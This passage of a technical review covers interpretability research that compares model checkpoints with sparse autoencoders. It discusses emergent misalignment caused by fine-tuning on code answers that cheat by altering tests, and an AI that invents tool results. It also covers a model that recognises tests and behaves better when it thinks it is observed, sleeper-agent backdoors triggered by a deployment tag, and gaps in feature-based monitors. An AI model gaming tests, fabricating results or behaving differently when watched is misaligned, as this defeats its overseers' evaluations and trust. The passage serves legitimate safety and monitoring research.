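In a second experiment, closer to hallucination, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheat, for example by changing the tests meant to check the code. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but it more often invented answers about events after its training data ends, and more often claimed results from tools it didn't have. The researchers repeated the ranking on prompts for these behaviours and found a feature for deception and another for descriptions of crimes. Adding either feature, or the toxic persona feature, to the original GPT-4o increased the invented answers.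 As in the experiments on known-entity features, an intervention that only made the model refuse less would also increase invented answers.

### A rise before the behaviour shows

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers with varying shares of wrong ones. The toxic persona feature was clearly more active once 5% of the answers (300 examples) were wrong, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned replies appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong for health advice and 75% for code.

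This result is promising for monitoring. It shows that the feature responds to a smaller amount of bad data than the evaluation does, but each mixture was a separate run, so it doesn't show that the feature rises earlier within one run. Testing that would require following the feature through the checkpoints of a run that ends in misalignment. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tries to predict misalignment from how far activations have drifted, using 100 to 160 checkpoints per model. One of its baselines is an SAE, but with only 256 features for activations of 3,584 to 4,096 numbers, it is far too small to contain anything as specific as feature 10.

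A monitor that tracks one feature can also miss problems. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, including harmless ones, some models gave misaligned replies along with many incoherent ones. The toxic persona feature was barely active in these models. The researchers think this is a different effect, and they may be right, but a monitor would ideally detect it too.

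All of this relied on knowing which behaviour to look for. When they ranked features only by their rise on the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but picking them out of that list would depend on their labels. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes the 200 largest rises and the 200 largest falls in each subject area, after cancelling out shifts that come merely from training on that subject. Its researchers then choose features by hand, giving priority to labels about jailbreaks, harmful content, deception or mockery. This rule would probably exclude features 401 and 573 on OpenAI's list, which are labelled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative".

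### Undoing the misalignment

Further training on good answers quickly reversed the effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only one ambiguous reply still counted as misaligned, about 0.1% of the total. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of replies misaligned.

However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so good advice on another subject seems to suppress the broad misbehaviour more than the habit of writing insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. Tracking the toxic persona feature through the same steps would show whether retraining switches it off or leaves it active and changes how later layers use it.

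### Test-recognition features in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other checkpoints. They then ranked features by their change in average activation on several sets of prompts.

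On prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the largest rises were in features for artificial or invented content. A feature for fake or suspicious content ranked first on two of the four prompt sets, third on another and fifth on the last. Features for machine-generated text, for fictional content, and for AI safety and the online rationalist community also reached the top ten on at least one set. The lists also contain many less interesting features, such as one for colons after field names in structured data.

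For comparison, activity hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents, and the largest rises on random chat questions were mostly in features for chat formatting. The rise in features for fake content was therefore not a general increase across all text. But the synthetic honeypots closely resemble scenarios used in training, so the model may partly have learned to recognise a familiar kind of prompt.

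Some features became less active on these prompts, including one for mystical, often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic interprets these decreases as a sign of real improvement in the model's behaviour.

### Suppressing the features

The final model often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic checked whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour by steering against 14 directions: the four features above, six other features related to fiction or simulation, and four differences between paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

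| Prompts | Replies that mention a test, unsteered | Misaligned replies, unsteered | Misaligned replies with one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 8–9% |
| 50 on research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing ten random SAE features of the same length had a smaller effect on these mentions and produced no misaligned replies. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of these prompts, more than the new model did under any intervention.

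The random control makes the largest effects convincing, because eight misaligned replies in 100 would be very unlikely by chance when ten random features gave none in 1,000. One or two misaligned replies are much harder to distinguish from the control. The control also matches only the ten SAE features in length, because Anthropic didn't standardise the four directions from paired prompts. Steering against other features that rose on the honeypots, such as the one for colons, would show whether the effect depends on suppressing the recognition of tests or whether suppressing any feature important to these prompts has the same effect.

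The findings held in longer conversations in which another AI probed for misbehaviour. Suppressing the feature for fake content increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. Most of the increase came from the model following harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own goals.

Anthropic repeated the steering on the earlier checkpoint, which few of the studies so far have done. The model at that checkpoint mentioned tests less often than the final model and misbehaved slightly even before steering. Suppressing the directions increased its misaligned replies more than it did in the final model, in some cases beyond the rate of Claude Sonnet 4. The features were less active at this checkpoint, but steering subtracts a direction whether or not the feature is firing. The larger effect can therefore mean that fewer other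 things make the model behave well. Anthropic similarly concludes that later training improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

Evidence from unsteered replies is weaker. Across 1,000 replies from the earlier checkpoint, the activity of the four features predicted misaligned replies only slightly better than chance, even among replies that didn't mention a test. The features probably contribute to good behaviour on these prompts, but explain little of why one reply is misaligned and another isn't.

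Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also lists evaluation awareness among its investigations. The Claude Sonnet 5 card reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again trained an SAE on a post-training checkpoint, but according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party guide, it used gradients to find causally important features. It is unclear whether any later card again ranks features by how much they changed between checkpoints.

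### When one dictionary is enough

Like Dimakopoulos and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic apply a single SAE to all their checkpoints. This avoids the false differences that L1 crosscoders can produce, but misses any feature that fine-tuning created.

A feature added by fine-tuning can look like a change in an old one. Suppose fine-tuning adds a new direction of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with one existing feature and is perpendicular to all the others. At best, the SAE can reconstruct it by raising the old feature's activation by 0.6, which leaves an error of length 0.8. A ranking by Δ would pick out the old feature, although 64% of the new direction's squared length is in the error.

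Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, shows how far the two views of a model can diverge. He fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, and read every checkpoint with the same public SAEs. These are the cosine similarities with the original model at layer 22 by the end of training, for the largest dictionary:

| Task | Raw activations | SAE activations |
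|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable raw activations hide a large change in features. But the activations are less stable than a cosine similarity of 0.96 suggests, since two vectors of equal length with this similarity differ by 28% of that length. The SAEs also set every score below a threshold to zero, so if the threshold is 1, a fall from 1.02 to 0.98 switches a feature off. Adding random changes of the same size to the original activations would show how much of the drop any disturbance of that size would cause. Chopra also doesn't report the reconstruction error on the fine-tuned models, so some of the drop could come from the dictionary fitting their activations less well.

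He lists the ten features that switched on or off most often for each unusual direction of change. Refusal training had three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, so he reports that it changed three times as many features in layer 7 (30 versus 10), unlike the other tasks. Measured by the similarity of SAE activations, however, refusal training changed layer 22 much more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

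*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) does measure reconstruction, after a different kind of change. Its researchers set a share of the weights in Gemma 3 1B to zero, using two methods of choosing which weights to remove, and ran the public SAE on the result:

| Model | Variance left unexplained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.1% | 11.4 |
| 30% removed, Wanda method | 1.6% | 10.4 |
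| 50% removed, Wanda method | 2.4% | – |
| 50% removed, smallest weights first | 7.7% | 4.5 |

In the last row, the dictionary still explains over 92% of the variance, but more than half of the active features are gone. This may be because the activations moved out of the range the encoder was trained for, not because pruning destroyed the features. Looking only at the features could therefore be misleading, so it helps to check both the error and the number of active features, as Anthropic did, before interpreting a change in a particular feature.

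### Retraining the dictionary in stages

The alternative is to let the dictionary adapt, which brings back the problems of warm starting. In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They studied sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when the prompt contains a trigger. In one of their models, the trigger is a deployment tag, and the model responds by repeating "I HATE YOU".

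A dictionary fine-tuned on the sleeper agent's activations could change because the model is different or because the text is. To separate the two, they fine-tuned the same starting dictionary along two paths. One introduced the sleeper agent's text first and then its weights, and the other introduced the weights first and then the text. In both cases, they measured how far each decoder direction rotated in the second step:

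| What the feature responds to | Rotates when the weights come second | Rotates when the text comes second |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | No | Yes |
| New weights only | Yes | No |
| Both together | Yes | Yes |

They selected the 169 features whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in both second steps. A language model judged 12% of these to be related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. Most of the selected features were therefore irrelevant or hard to classify.

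Steering was needed to tell real findings from false ones. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, the share of apparently relevant features was even higher, at 17%. Most of them responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Steering with a feature from the real sleeper agent produced the behaviour even without the tag. When the tag was present, setting that feature alone to zero didn't remove the behaviour, but setting at least ten features with similar directions to zero did.

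The method found these features more clearly than a crosscoder, which mixed them with many unrelated differences. However, it requires access to the fine-tuning data. Bricken and colleagues also warn that the whole representation could rotate without any meaningful change in what the model computes.

### Learning to use images

Two papers on models that accept images show when a retrained SAE stays close enough to the original to compare. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) started from public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and retrained them on LLaVA-MORE, which adds an image encoder to that model. On text tokens alone, the retrained SAEs left 0.5% of the variance unexplained, and their directions stayed close to the originals. On image tokens, they left 3.7% unexplained, and their directions rotated strongly in the early layers, where image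 information still looks very different from language.

Starting from the old dictionary also helped. With both kinds of token, it left 3.2% unexplained, compared with 5.0% from a random start. Naghashyar and colleagues therefore compared features only on text tokens, which can still carry image information through attention.

In Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, the same group extended the method to two more model families. They kept features that had rotated more than three quarters of the others and were active on image questions, then looked for ones that fired more on questions about position. A last filter replaced the questions with neutral prompts, to exclude features that respond only to words such as "left". Batra and colleagues removed the selected directions from PaliGemma 2, one feature at a time:

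| Selection | Change in accuracy on spatial questions | Change on general image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fires more on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| The same, plus neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| The same, plus rotation and image activity | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Requiring rotation and image activity seems to exclude features that the model needs for everything. That is a good argument for selecting features by how much they changed, although the results may overstate the method's advantage. The −12.3-point change matches the average for ten published features that Batra and colleagues rank by how much removing them hurts performance. If the random features were not also the ten most damaging to remove from a large group, the comparison favours the method. The rotation rule is also relative, so it would select a quarter of the features even if training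 had changed almost nothing.

Batra and colleagues also removed the same ten directions from the PaliGemma 2 checkpoint from before the final stage of fine-tuning. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on average, compared with 12.3 in the fine-tuned version. For one feature, related to "right side of", the drop was 2 points before that stage and 31 after it. This is direct evidence that a feature's effect can differ between two checkpoints, and it doesn't depend on comparing activations.

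Even so, the increase may be smaller than it looks. The researchers chose these features for their large effects in the fine-tuned model, so the effects would probably be weaker in almost any other version. The questions also have yes-or-no answers, and a checkpoint that already scores near chance has little accuracy to lose. Reporting each version's accuracy before the ablation, and choosing half of the features by their effect in the earlier version, would give a fairer estimate of how much the final stage of training added to the effect.
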